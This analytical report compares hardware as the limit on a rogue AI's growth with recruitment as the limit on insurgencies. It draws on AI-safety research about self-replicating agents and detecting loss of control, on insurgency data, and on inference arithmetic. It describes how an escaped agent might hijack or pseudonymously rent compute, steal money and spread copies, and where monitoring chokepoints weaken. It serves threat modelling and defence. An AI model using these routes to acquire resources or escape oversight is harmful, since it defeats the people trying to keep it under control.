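# Compute as the limit on a rogue AI, compared with manpower as the limit on an insurgency

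## What is being compared

An insurgency is an organised armed movement that fights a government from within a civilian population. A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts without the authorisation of any person or organisation entitled to stop it. To gain a hundred fighters, an insurgency must persuade, pay or force a hundred people to join. A rogue AI can easily copy its software instead of recruiting, but to run a hundred more copies it needs chips, memory, electricity and network access, nearly all of which already belong to somebody.

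The question is whether hardware limits a rogue AI's growth the way recruits limit an insurgency's. If so, it also matters whether machines are easier to find than people, whether fewer parties control them, and whether an opponent can take them away. An insurgency can survive heavy losses as long as people keep joining it. A rogue AI's ability to do the same depends on how hard it is to find another machine.

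### The terms

Writers on AI risk define "rogue" slightly differently. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, applies the word to a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, use the term "loss-of-control scenario" only where there is no clear path to regaining control. A definition based on authorisation is broader than theirs, because it also covers a system that an engineer will soon find and switch off.

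Some cases are hard to classify. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system itself pursues outcomes that conflict with human values. A criminal who runs a stolen model on a private server is misusing it, and can shut it down. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) covers both self-replicating agents that people release deliberately and replication that an agent starts by itself. The difference between these is small where hardware is concerned, because a released agent that nobody commands any longer needs machines just as an escaped one does.

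The comparison with recruitment fits one kind of loss of control much better than another. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect an AI system beyond human control. Their paper, *Signals in the Noise*, uses two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates computing power and money. In the second, an institution installs an agent with wide powers (their example is a military supply system) and the agent gradually exceeds its remit. The second agent doesn't need to look for hardware because the institution supplies it. Bollinger and colleagues consider this case the more urgent of the two, so even a strict limit on hardware would leave an important part of the problem untouched. They also caution that calling an AI system a "threat actor" can suggest human intentions where there may be none. Writing that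 a system acquires machines or hides its traffic describes only its behaviour.

The remaining terms are technical. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does with a given input. They sit in a file, and a model must have that file wherever it runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model; other developers keep theirs on their own or rented servers. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic involved, usually a graphics processor (GPU), though Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit. Compute is the processing capacity on which a model runs: chips, memory and the power for them. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more widely, for software and data centres too.)

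### Why copying the file is not enough

A model's weights do no work while they sit on a disk. To produce a word, a machine has to load them into memory and run the input through them on an accelerator, which must repeat the arithmetic for every further word. A server with one accelerator therefore does no more work with a thousand copies of the weights than with one.

A working copy of an AI agent needs more than the model weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete and functional only when the weights, the application code and the runtime environment are all in place on another machine. The application code is needed because a model on its own only responds to input, so other software has to give it tasks, let it use tools and record what it has done. A rogue system running on one of the most capable models would first have to smuggle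 out or recreate its weights, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that running them may then take specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware.

A human recruit comes with the equivalent of all this. The recruit needs food, a weapon and some training, but can already see, walk and make decisions. This is the basic reason to expect an insurgency to be short of people and a rogue AI to be short of machines.

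An agent could operate without copying model weights. Bollinger and colleagues point out that commercial providers sell inference to customers who can remain pseudonymous, so an agent could consist of some code, a stored memory and an account through which it rents access to a model. The agent still needs hardware, but it uses the provider's accelerators and depends on the provider's willingness to keep serving the account.

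In this report, an insurgency's human base means its fighters, helpers and potential recruits, and a rogue AI's hardware base means the chips, power and network access that its copies run on. The AI's carrying capacity is the largest number of copies that the available hardware can run at once.

### Binding constraints

When a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one determines how much can be made. Economists call that input the binding constraint because only more of it would increase output.

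Take some invented figures. Each running copy of a rogue AI needs 4 accelerators and $50 a day for accounts, storage and network access. The system controls 400 accelerators and has an income of $2,500 a day. The number of copies it can run is

N = min(400 / 4, 2,500 / 50) = min(100, 50) = 50.

At an income of $2,500 a day, money limits the number of copies the AI can run, so another 400 accelerators would add none. If income triples to $7,500 a day, the AI could pay for 150 copies but run only 100, because it would have too few accelerators. Running all 150 would take another 200.

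An opponent can use the same arithmetic to decide which resource to target. In the starting position, an authority that seizes 100 of the 400 accelerators has no visible effect, since the remaining 300 could support 75 copies and there is money for only 50. It would have to seize more than 200 to stop even one copy.

An insurgency works the same way. A band with 300 volunteers, 120 rifles and food for 200 people can field 120 armed fighters. If it captures 200 more rifles, it can field 200, but it can't feed the other 100 volunteers. Manpower therefore doesn't have to be the limit on an insurgency, and research on rebel recruitment is needed to establish whether it usually is.

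Real inputs are less rigid than this. Money buys rifles, and fighters with rifles can extort money. If accelerators can be rented at a going rate, money can buy the use of chips, so the two limits become a single budget. Chips are then a separate limit only when sellers run out or refuse to sell. "Hardware is the limit" can therefore mean either a physical shortage or a refusal to sell, and these call for quite different policies.

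Counting copies also leaves out how capable each copy is. Bollinger and colleagues stress that an AI agent's capability, unlike a human adversary's, scales with compute, and greater capability may help the agent obtain more resources. Part of the reason is what Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling, where a model uses extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A rogue AI could thus use a given stock of chips to run many copies, or fewer copies that reason for longer. An insurgent commander has no real equivalent of the second option, because extra recruits do not make the existing fighters think better.

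The binding constraint on an insurgency could be people, money, arms, secrecy or leadership. People includes both the fighters and the villagers who feed, warn and hide them. For a rogue AI, the binding constraint could be skill, chips, power, money or secrecy.

Skill belongs on the list because a system that cannot break into a machine, or rent one and install itself there, will not grow however many chips exist. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that agents could not yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, but the assessment they cite for this dates from 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports that models can do both. If that newer result holds up outside the laboratory, skill is no longer the binding constraint for at least some models, and the question about hardware becomes practical.

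Electricity is a separate requirement from chips because an accelerator can't run without it, though the owner of a hijacked machine pays the bill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI could get money by copying North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft.

The AI list omits leadership because the copies in Bollinger and colleagues' profile can share weights and goals. Any copy could do what the first one did, so there is no commander to capture. The profile also describes an agent with no associates and no communications network to trace. The claim about the network seems too strong, because copies that work together on separate machines have to exchange messages, and messages leave traces.

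An insurgency and a rogue AI both need secrecy, which becomes harder to keep as they grow. Any new recruit could inform on the insurgency, while each new copy of the AI produces network traffic and, on rented machines, a bill that someone could notice.

### Visible, concentrated, interdictable

Arguments that hardware is a rogue AI's weak point often treat three separate properties as one. A base is visible if an opponent can find it and tell it apart from its surroundings. Telling an adversary's people or machines from the innocent ones around them is called the identification problem, and it is usually harder than finding them. A base is concentrated if a few places or owners hold most of it. It is interdictable if the opponent can cut the adversary off from it by legal, technical or physical means, with consequences the opponent is willing to accept.

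An army may know where an insurgency recruits and still be unable to stop it. For example, an insurgency may recruit in a refugee camp where thousands of potential recruits live. Everyone knows where the camp is, but the army may not know which inhabitants are recruiters, and most governments would not accept the consequences of emptying the camp.

Data centres raise a similar difficulty. The building is easy to see, but a rogue job among thousands of legitimate ones is visible, if at all, to the company that runs the servers, and most such companies are not the ones looking for AI systems out of control. Bollinger and colleagues argue that inference for the most capable models runs through a small number of cloud providers worldwide, and they consider this chokepoint the most reliable place to look for a rogue agent. However, they judge it only moderately feasible to watch traffic to the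 providers from outside. They give a low rating to spotting an AI system that copies itself across infrastructure, unless the observer has regulatory access, in which case the rating is high. External traces also shrink as agents move from the cloud to privately owned machines, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

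A government can know who its adversary is and still be unable to cut it off. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour exercise four times with current and former American officials and policy analysts, who played senior members of the National Security Council. In the first half, nobody knew who was behind a massive cyberattack, and the players already doubted that a coordinated shutdown of robots, vehicles and other networked machinery was possible. In the second half, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide. The attacker's identity mattered a lot to the players because their choice of response depended on it. But many of them thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario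 assumed this spread, so the exercise is not evidence that it is likely. The exercise does suggest that a government that has identified such an enemy still needs prepared means of acting against it.

People most easily forget the part of the definition that covers the harm a countermeasure does to humans. Vermeer examined nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground, and concluded that they could make sense only if they hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to keep resisting. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its findings apply mainly to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, rather than one that still occupies a few buildings.

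Much of the disagreement depends on whether an author has in mind a model small enough to run on ordinary machines or one that only a few providers can run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts a growing, physically scattered population of agents with "no single off switch", while Bollinger and colleagues see a chokepoint. Both could be right, the first about small models and the second about large ones. The size of the model that goes rogue may therefore matter as much as the number of chips in the world.

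### Two literatures that rarely meet

Research on the AI side began with lists of dangerous capabilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces it to threat models from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, and from the developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These threat models use different concepts, but all of them include self-replication, and the other main headings are resource acquisition and self-improvement. Developers then used them to evaluate their own systems. Researchers usually test whether a system can perform a step at all. They pay less attention to how many copies would result and what would stop them, although METR's later threat model of rogue replication does address these questions.

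Students of insurgency have asked about manpower for much longer, and they have had real wars to study. Some also build simulations. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (2016) describes models in which simulated participants choose an action at each step, and their attributes and relations change as a result. A step often represents a week or a month, so a five-year intervention takes 60 monthly steps. Bollinger and colleagues think an AI agent could acquire its resources within hours. If so, a whole phase of growth could fit inside one step of such a model, though buying, shipping and installing chips would still take the usual time.

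There is also less evidence about rogue AI than about insurgencies. Bollinger and colleagues did their work in twelve weeks, and in June 2026 they knew of no confirmed incident to check it against. Military thinking has done little to close the gap. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that traditional defence planning considers states and armed groups, all of them human, but not self-directed AI systems.

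No published study seems to compare recruits with compute directly. The closest in name is the "Robot Insurgency" scenario in the exercise by Smith and colleagues, but that exercise is about how a government would respond to an attack. The comparison therefore has to draw on separate research on civil wars and AI risk, and a finding about guerrillas applies to AI only where the same mechanism operates in both.

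## How recruitment limits an insurgency

The size of an insurgent force depends on how many people join it and how many leave. For any month,

fighters at the end = fighters at the start + (volunteers + paid recruits + conscripts + foreign fighters) − (deaths + captures + desertions + defections).

A deserter leaves the movement, while a defector goes over to the government. "Conscripts" covers anyone the movement forces to join, including people it abducts. The categories overlap, since someone may join for both the cause and the pay, and real counts need more of them. For example, the CIA's *The Attrition of Vietnamese Communist Forces, 1968-1969* also counts fighters who died of sickness or were disabled by wounds.

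An insurgency can lose many people because they quit. In *A Reassessment of the Manpower Resources of the Vietnamese Communists*, the CIA expected about 11,500 Communist fighters to defect under a South Vietnamese amnesty programme in 1966 and judged that unrecorded desertions were at least as numerous, which makes about 23,000 departures or more in one year. In Malaya, where Communist guerrillas fought the British and then the Malayan government from 1948 to 1960, the government offered well-publicised rewards for surrender, which Komer (1972) lists among its innovations in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*. Over the course of the conflict, 2,702 guerrillas surrendered, while government forces killed 6,710 and captured 1,287. These losses add up to 10,699, but the guerrillas' strength was only a little over 7,000, so the movement must have replaced many of the people it lost.

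### Vietnam in early 1968

During the Vietnam War the American government tried to measure every term of this equation. Its opponents in South Vietnam were the Viet Cong, mostly southern insurgents, and North Vietnamese soldiers who had infiltrated the South. In 1968 the CIA's *North Vietnam's Ability to Withstand Manpower Attrition* put total Communist losses at more than 32,000 a month, over 90 per cent of them in South Vietnam. It put Viet Cong recruitment at 7,000 to 10,000 a month. The CIA also estimated that Communist strength rose by only about 10,000 between 1 January and 30 April, with sharp swings in between.

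The number of soldiers who arrived from the North is then whatever makes the equation balance. Ninety per cent of 32,000 is about 29,000 a month, or 116,000 over four months. In the same period the Viet Cong would have recruited 28,000 to 40,000 people. So

arrivals from the North = 10,000 + 116,000 − (28,000 to 40,000) = 86,000 to 98,000.

According to the CIA, Hanoi had put at least 150,000 people into the infiltration pipeline, well above this result. Some were presumably still on the way at the end of April, and the figures may cover different dates. Any error in the other numbers also affects the result, so it is only a rough check.

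Recruitment in the South replaced only between a quarter and a third of Communist losses. If losses had stayed the same and nobody had come from the North, Communist strength would have dropped by 76,000 to 88,000 in four months. Erik Villard, a specialist on the war, cites an American military estimate of 251,000 Communist troops in South Vietnam at the end of 1968, 26,000 more than a year earlier. By that estimate, the force began the year with 225,000 troops and would have lost more than a third of them by May 1968.

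Estimates of Communist losses and recruitment in Vietnam were less certain than they look. American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", beyond which the Communists could no longer replace their losses. Earlier in the war, Time's *The War* suggested that they might have reached it, with losses as high as 15,000 a month against 3,000 to 5,500 new Viet Cong recruits and 6,000 to 7,000 infiltrators. On those figures, the force was shrinking by at least 2,500 in the worst months. But a CIA analysis using data from May 1967 put recruitment and infiltration together at up to 14,000 a month, with losses approaching that figure but probably not exceeding it. The official count of the insurgent organisation was 292,000, but the same analysis suggested that the true number might be around half a million. With a base that large, the CIA found it hard to see how the Communists could soon run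 short of replacements.

Whether manpower was the limit also depends on whether one counts North Vietnam's population as well as southern recruits. In October 1967 the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam* called manpower a major problem for the Communists, because losses were rising and recruitment in the South was getting harder. Yet an American intelligence estimate of the same year, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, judged that North Vietnam probably had enough people to support the war for at least another year or so. The CIA's study of attrition in 1968 and 1969 assumed losses in South Vietnam of 800 a day, or roughly 300,000 a year, and calculated that the North could move 700,000 people into military service over the two years. That would cover the 600,000 losses without any southern recruits, though it leaves out losses in Laos.

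The CIA concluded in 1968 that Hanoi's strategy would depend more on political judgement than on physical capability. The Viet Cong, as a southern movement, were short of people, but the war effort as a whole had enough because North Vietnam could conscript for it.

### Why joining is hard to obtain

Unlike a government, an insurgency cannot conscript by law, so it usually has to persuade people to do something dangerous. A sympathiser has a good reason to let others take the risk, because if the rebels win, everyone in the country lives under the new regime, including those who stayed at home. Economists call this the free-rider problem, whose standard statement is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

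A simple inequality shows how severe it can be. A person who weighs only costs and benefits will join if

p × B + R > C,

where B is what victory is worth to that person, p is how much one more fighter raises the chance of victory, R is any reward that only members receive, and C is the expected cost of joining, including the risk of death. Suppose victory is worth $50,000 to a farmer and one more fighter raises the chance of it by 1 in 10,000. Then p × B is $5. Almost any danger outweighs that, however much the farmer wants the rebels to win, so R has to do nearly all the work.

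Samuel Popkin, who studied Vietnamese peasants in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), argued that rebel leaders solve the problem by giving participants material benefits that others don't get. Social scientists call these selective incentives. They can be wages, loot, land or a share of the drug trade.

Protection can work the same way. C is the danger of joining minus the danger of staying out, and in some wars staying out is very dangerous. In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein (2006) describes the experience of a Ugandan villager he calls Samuel in 1981. Government soldiers regularly threatened and punished people in Samuel's village, and they shot a man who had volunteered to lead them to a rebel camp. Samuel and his father began to feed the rebels, and Samuel later joined a village council the rebels had set up. The councils organised local militias to warn of attacks and also found recruits.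 Where even informers for the government aren't safe, the free-rider problem is much weaker than it would be under the inequality with a large C.

### What money buys

Weinstein argues that rich movements can recruit by offering immediate rewards, but that this attracts the wrong people. He divides potential recruits into investors, who are committed to the cause and will accept hardship now for a reward after victory, and consumers, who want a reward soon. The leader doesn't know which type a recruit is, though the recruit does.

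A movement with diamonds, drugs or a foreign patron can pay recruits from the start. The pay attracts consumers, and the leader cannot easily tell them from investors. A poor movement can only promise rewards, and people believe its promises only if they already have some tie to the leaders, such as a shared ethnicity, religion or ideology. Because the work is risky and the pay doubtful, most of those who join are investors, so a lack of money helps screen out consumers. An earlier article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, compares the effect of wealth to the "resource curse" of states with rich natural resources and weak institutions.

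Weinstein tested this on four groups in three wars, using interviews with nearly two hundred fighters and civilians. The National Resistance Army (NRA) in Uganda relied on ethnic ties and Peru's Shining Path on ideology; both kept discipline and used violence selectively. Renamo in Mozambique had an outside patron, and its fighters robbed, raped and mutilated civilians on a large scale. The fourth group is the most useful for the argument because it was part of the Shining Path. This regional committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley lived off the drug trade and, unlike the national organisation, became notorious for indiscipline and mistreating civilians.

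Four cases can't settle the matter. Weinstein chose wars in which the state was about equally weak, and he notes that a strong state may prevent an insurgency from forming at all, however many resources the rebels have. Renamo also abducted recruits as well as attracting opportunists; one of Weinstein's own interviewees saw it take boys from his village in 1979. And *Who Can We Trust with a Gun*, a study of militias in Sierra Leone, points out that an armed group's resources can stay the same for many years while the quality of its recruits changes a great deal. How recruiters choose among volunteers must therefore matter as well as what the group can pay.

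More recruits don't always help an insurgency. Still, an undisciplined force can last, as Renamo showed by fighting for sixteen years.

### Who joined in Sierra Leone

The best-known test of these theories using data on individuals comes from Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991 to 2002. The main rebel group was the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), and its opponents included a pro-government militia, the Civil Defence Forces. In 2003 Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters from the different factions and, for comparison, 184 people who had not fought. They published the results on recruitment in *Who Fights?* (2008).

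The study tested three explanations for why people join: grievance, selective incentives, and pressure from the recruit's friends and community. It found some evidence for all three. Poverty and lack of education, which researchers often take as signs of grievance, were associated with joining the rebels, but also with joining the militia that fought them. Poor young men were more likely to fight, but their poverty did not determine which side they joined.

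The survey's second surprise was that the great majority of the RUF's fighters said the group had abducted them. Much the same characteristics predicted who was abducted and who volunteered. A researcher who saw only that RUF fighters were poor and uneducated might conclude that poverty had driven them to rebel, when the RUF had seized most of them. However, former fighters may have a motive to say they had no choice, and the survey could not include those who had died.

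In surveys of twelve armed groups in Colombia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Uganda, the share of recruits who were forced to join ranged from 2 to 99 per cent, with an average of 30 per cent.

### Recruitment by force

Abduction avoids the free-rider problem, so a movement that nobody supports can grow by abducting recruits, but those recruits want to leave. The most detailed evidence is about the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group in northern Uganda under a spiritual leader, Joseph Kony. Blattman and Annan, in *The Consequences of Child Soldiering* (2010), surveyed young men in the region during the war.

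The researchers' main difficulty was that any current list of residents would omit people who had died or moved away. They drew 1,100 households from 2002 food-aid lists, found 93 per cent of them, and asked the head of each to list who had lived there in 1996, before most of the local abductions. From these rosters they sampled 870 surviving young men and interviewed 741. They also asked families about those who had died or never returned.

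The LRA abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people. Groups of ten to twenty rebels usually took them from their homes at night. Abductions in the sample lasted 8.9 months on average, but ranged from a day to ten years. About a third of the abductees became fighters. Eighty-four per cent eventually escaped, often in the confusion of battle, and almost all the others died. At the time of the study, no more than about 1,000 were still with the group.

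An armed group can take in many people and still be small if they don't stay long. When its size is roughly steady, the number of members equals the number who enter each year times the average stay in years. If the LRA took 60,000 to 80,000 people over 20 years, it took 3,000 to 4,000 a year. With an average stay of 8.9 months, it held only about 2,200 to 3,000 of them at a time. This estimate is crude, since most abductions came after 1996 and the average stay leaves out those who never came back. Even so, the LRA could probably have grown as much by doubling the length of stay as by doubling abductions.

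*The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) tries to explain whom such a group will recruit. In its model, a rebel leader chooses between adults and children and offers either rewards or punishments. The recruit then decides how hard to try, and the leader sees only whether the task succeeded. Under ordinary assumptions, the leader never benefits from recruiting children if they fight less well than adults. The leader can benefit if children are easier to indoctrinate, have less to return to, or are less able to escape. Punishment becomes attractive when recruits have poor alternatives and the leader has little to lose by cruelty, for instance because a foreign sponsor funds the group and doesn't care about abuses.

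The Ugandan evidence fits this fairly well. Children took longer to train than adults and were less likely to become fighters until they were older, but they were easier for the LRA to indoctrinate and mislead, and less able to escape. Across a sample of African rebel groups, forced recruitment of children was most common where leaders could easily punish recruits. Beber and Blattman call that result provisional because data on rebel groups are scarce.

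### Vetting, training and the speed of growth

A group that relies on volunteers has to find out whom it is letting in. A Peace Science Digest summary of research on the recruitment of refugees compares the recruiter to an employer who can't observe whether a candidate has the right qualities, though a mistake in an illegal organisation can be dangerous. In Sierra Leone, according to *Who Can We Trust with a Gun*, militia recruiters used their social networks to learn volunteers' motives and skills and to exclude unsuitable ones. The recruitment chapter of *Inside Rebellion* describes rebel groups that screen candidates in this way and others that admit anyone who wants to join.

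Social ties also help an insurgency keep its members. *Recruitment and Allegiance* (Gates 2002) models how geography, ethnicity and ideology together shape both recruitment and the risk of defection.

Screening through acquaintances limits how fast a movement can grow, because the number of newcomers depends on how many existing members can vouch for them. As a rough formula,

recruits per month = min(volunteers, spare weapons, v × members),

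where v is the number of newcomers that an average member can vouch for and train in a month. Take an invented movement with 1,000 members, 500 volunteers a month and plenty of rifles. If each member can bring in one newcomer every ten months, v is 0.1 and the movement can absorb 100 people. With monthly losses of 80 it grows by 2 per cent a month, and another thousand volunteers would make no difference. If the government then arrests half the members, intake falls to 50 although just as many people want to join.

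An insurgent leader can recruit faster by skipping vetting, but this lets in more informers and thieves, and training still takes time. The Lord's Resistance Army, which did not need to trust anyone, gave abductees a gun only after a few months. It also forced about a fifth of them to kill somebody, partly to bind them to the group. Identical copies of a rogue AI would need neither vetting nor training.

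Insurgencies have still sometimes grown quickly. Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. That September, the CIA raised its estimate of the group's strength from about 10,000 fighters to between 20,000 and 31,500. The CIA attributed the new figure to better intelligence as well as to stronger recruitment after the summer's victories, so the group at most doubled or tripled within months. Islamic State also held cities and could recruit openly, which most insurgencies can't do.

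Expected growth was slower in Vietnam, even with a state supporting the insurgents. *NIE 14.3 66*, an American estimate from 1966, projected that Communist regular forces would grow by about two-thirds that year, a net gain of some 50,000, to reach about 125,000. North Vietnam was probably sending one or two infantry regiments a month at the time.

### When something else runs out first

Manpower limits an insurgency when the movement has weapons, supplies and a reasonably safe way to take in newcomers, but too few people are willing to join or stay. This was true of the Viet Cong in 1967 and 1968. When North Vietnam sent more soldiers, Communist strength in the South held up and had grown by the end of the year, so weapons and food cannot have been limiting it.

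The same test works for other movements that got much more of one input. The LRA had few willing recruits from the start and was abducting people by the end of the 1980s, but its activity stayed low for years. In 1994 and 1995 the government of Sudan began supplying it with weapons and territory for bases, and after 1996 its attacks and abductions rose steeply. Northern Uganda had plenty of young people to abduct before this help arrived, but the LRA had lacked arms and somewhere to keep its captives. Once it had both, it could take the people it needed by force, so its apparent shortage of manpower was largely a shortage of equipment.

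The NRA had a similar shortage at the start. It began its war in February 1981 with 27 guns, not enough for all its men, and its first target was an army training school at Kabamba, where it hoped to capture more guns.

A group that mainly attracts what Weinstein calls consumers can be only as large as its income or opportunities for looting allow, because consumers join for quick rewards and have little reason to stay if the rewards stop. An opponent might therefore shrink the group by cutting off a smuggling route, without persuading anyone to stay at home. Even North Vietnam's supply of soldiers depended on outside resources. The CIA thought the country could take soldiers from its civilian labour force without excessive strain only as long as its Communist allies kept sending more food and consumer goods.

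An insurgency also needs secrecy, which extra recruits can make harder to keep. The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, at first organised its members in companies and battalions like an army. In the late 1970s it moved many of them into small cells whose members knew little about the rest of the organisation, so that an informer or a prisoner under interrogation could give away less. In *Northern Ireland: Future Terrorist Trends* (1978), Brigadier James Glover of the British Army judged that the new structure let a small number of activists keep up a disproportionate level of violence, and he expected the IRA to find the manpower it needed.

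Libya sent the IRA several large shipments of arms in the mid-1980s, but the IRA did not rebuild its old battalions to use them. Its size therefore seems to have depended mainly on how many people it could trust. But the reorganisation doesn't prove that the IRA turned away large numbers of volunteers, and rural units changed less than urban ones.

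## What one running copy of an AI needs

An insurgent leader can measure strength by counting fighters. Counting copies of a rogue AI is a less reliable measure, because the hardware each copy needs depends on the size of the model, and one copy can work on many tasks at once. The first requirement is memory, because a copy can't run without enough of it.

### Memory

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to fit all its parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, into the memory of one or more accelerators:

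memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes. Rounding each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so it fits on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports running a model of this size on one such chip and a model with 122 billion parameters on two. At 2 bytes per parameter, the larger model would need 244 GB, more than the 160 GB on two chips, so it was presumably compressed.

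The strongest open-weight models are much bigger. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts its size at over 1 TB. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about a trillion. For the weights alone, the requirements are:

| Parameters | Size at 2 bytes | 80 GB accelerators | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators |
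|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 4 | 61 GB | 1 |
| 744 billion | 1.49 TB | 19 | 372 GB | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

A running copy also needs working memory in addition to the memory that holds its weights. Most of it is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model has read or written so far in a task. Without the cache, the model would have to repeat that work for each new token. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 MB of cache for a task with 8,000 tokens, or 35 kB per token. At that rate, a task with 128,000 tokens, which a long coding job can easily reach, needs 4.5 GB. Running a hundred such jobs at once would take 450 GB, nearly as much as the compressed weights. Kimi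 uses a design that shrinks its cache, so other models may need considerably more.

### Speed

For each token that a model writes, the chip has to move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and with only one task running, this takes far longer than the arithmetic does. The speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory:

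seconds per token ≈ bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre accelerator, reads about 3 TB a second from memory. The 54 GB model therefore needs at least 54 ÷ 3,000 = 0.018 seconds per token, which limits it to about 55 tokens a second. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would raise the limit to about 220. Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs and found that the runs achieved about 30 per cent of the rated bandwidth, although part of that shortfall is time the chips spend exchanging data with each other.

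*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives a larger example, a 1.6 TB model running on 20 H100s that together read 60 TB a second. Reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle 99.8 per cent of the time.

Many large models avoid some of this reading by using only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so running a single task requires reading only about 16 GB per token at 4 bits per parameter. The other experts still have to be in memory because the next token may use them.

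Several accelerators can share the reading, but they then have to exchange results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, shows that adding chips beyond a certain number slows each token. With the splitting method Erdil models, each layer needs about four exchanges, so a model with 80 layers needs about 320 for every token. Inside a data centre, a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond. If every exchange took 20 milliseconds, as it might between distant machines on the internet, the exchanges alone would take about 6.4 seconds per token. Other ways of dividing a model need fewer exchanges, but a large copy still works best on machines next to each other.

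### Copies, sessions and machines

Since the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle, an operator can put them to work on other tasks. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many tasks together. Engineers call this batching. Erdil gives the time per token for short texts on one accelerator as

time per token = max(p × N ÷ B, 2 × N × b ÷ C),

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of tasks in the batch and C the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second. The first term is reading time and does not depend on b. The second is arithmetic time and grows with every task. Extra tasks are therefore free until the two are equal, which happens at

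b = p × C ÷ (2 × B).

If each parameter takes up 1 byte, and the chip performs 3 × 10^15 operations a second and has a memory bandwidth of 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, b is 500. An H100 could therefore work on 500 short tasks at once almost as fast as on one, if their caches fitted into its memory.

Long tasks reduce this number sharply. For a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI calculates that batching stops paying at about 870 simultaneous users if each sends 8,000 tokens of text, and at about 130 if each sends 25,000. It also estimates what all 3.4 million chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could produce. Dividing by the number of chips, and then by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch takes as the slowest acceptable speed, gives the number of tasks one chip can handle:

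| Text per request | All 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | Per chip | Simultaneous tasks per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 4 |

The number of AIs running therefore depends on whether one counts copies, sessions or machines. A copy is one set of weights loaded into memory, with the software around it. A session is one task with its own cache, and a machine is a piece of hardware. A rack of 72 chips might hold a single copy of Kimi K2.6 and run 870 sessions on it, or its 13.4 TB of memory could hold up to 26 copies. A thousand rogue agents could need six of these chips or 240, depending on how much text each agent has to keep in context.

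A rogue AI would also lose the efficiency of batching if it dispersed. A thousand sessions in one data centre can share a few copies of the weights. If the AI spread those sessions over a thousand separate machines, each machine would need enough memory for the whole model and would spend most of its time reading weights for one task.

### Electricity

Nvidia rates its H100 accelerator at up to 700 watts. A server with eight of them also has processors, fans and network cards, and can draw about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 per accelerator. If cooling and electrical losses add a fifth, the total is about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator.

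| Accelerators | Chips alone | With server and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 1.5 kW |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 150 MW |

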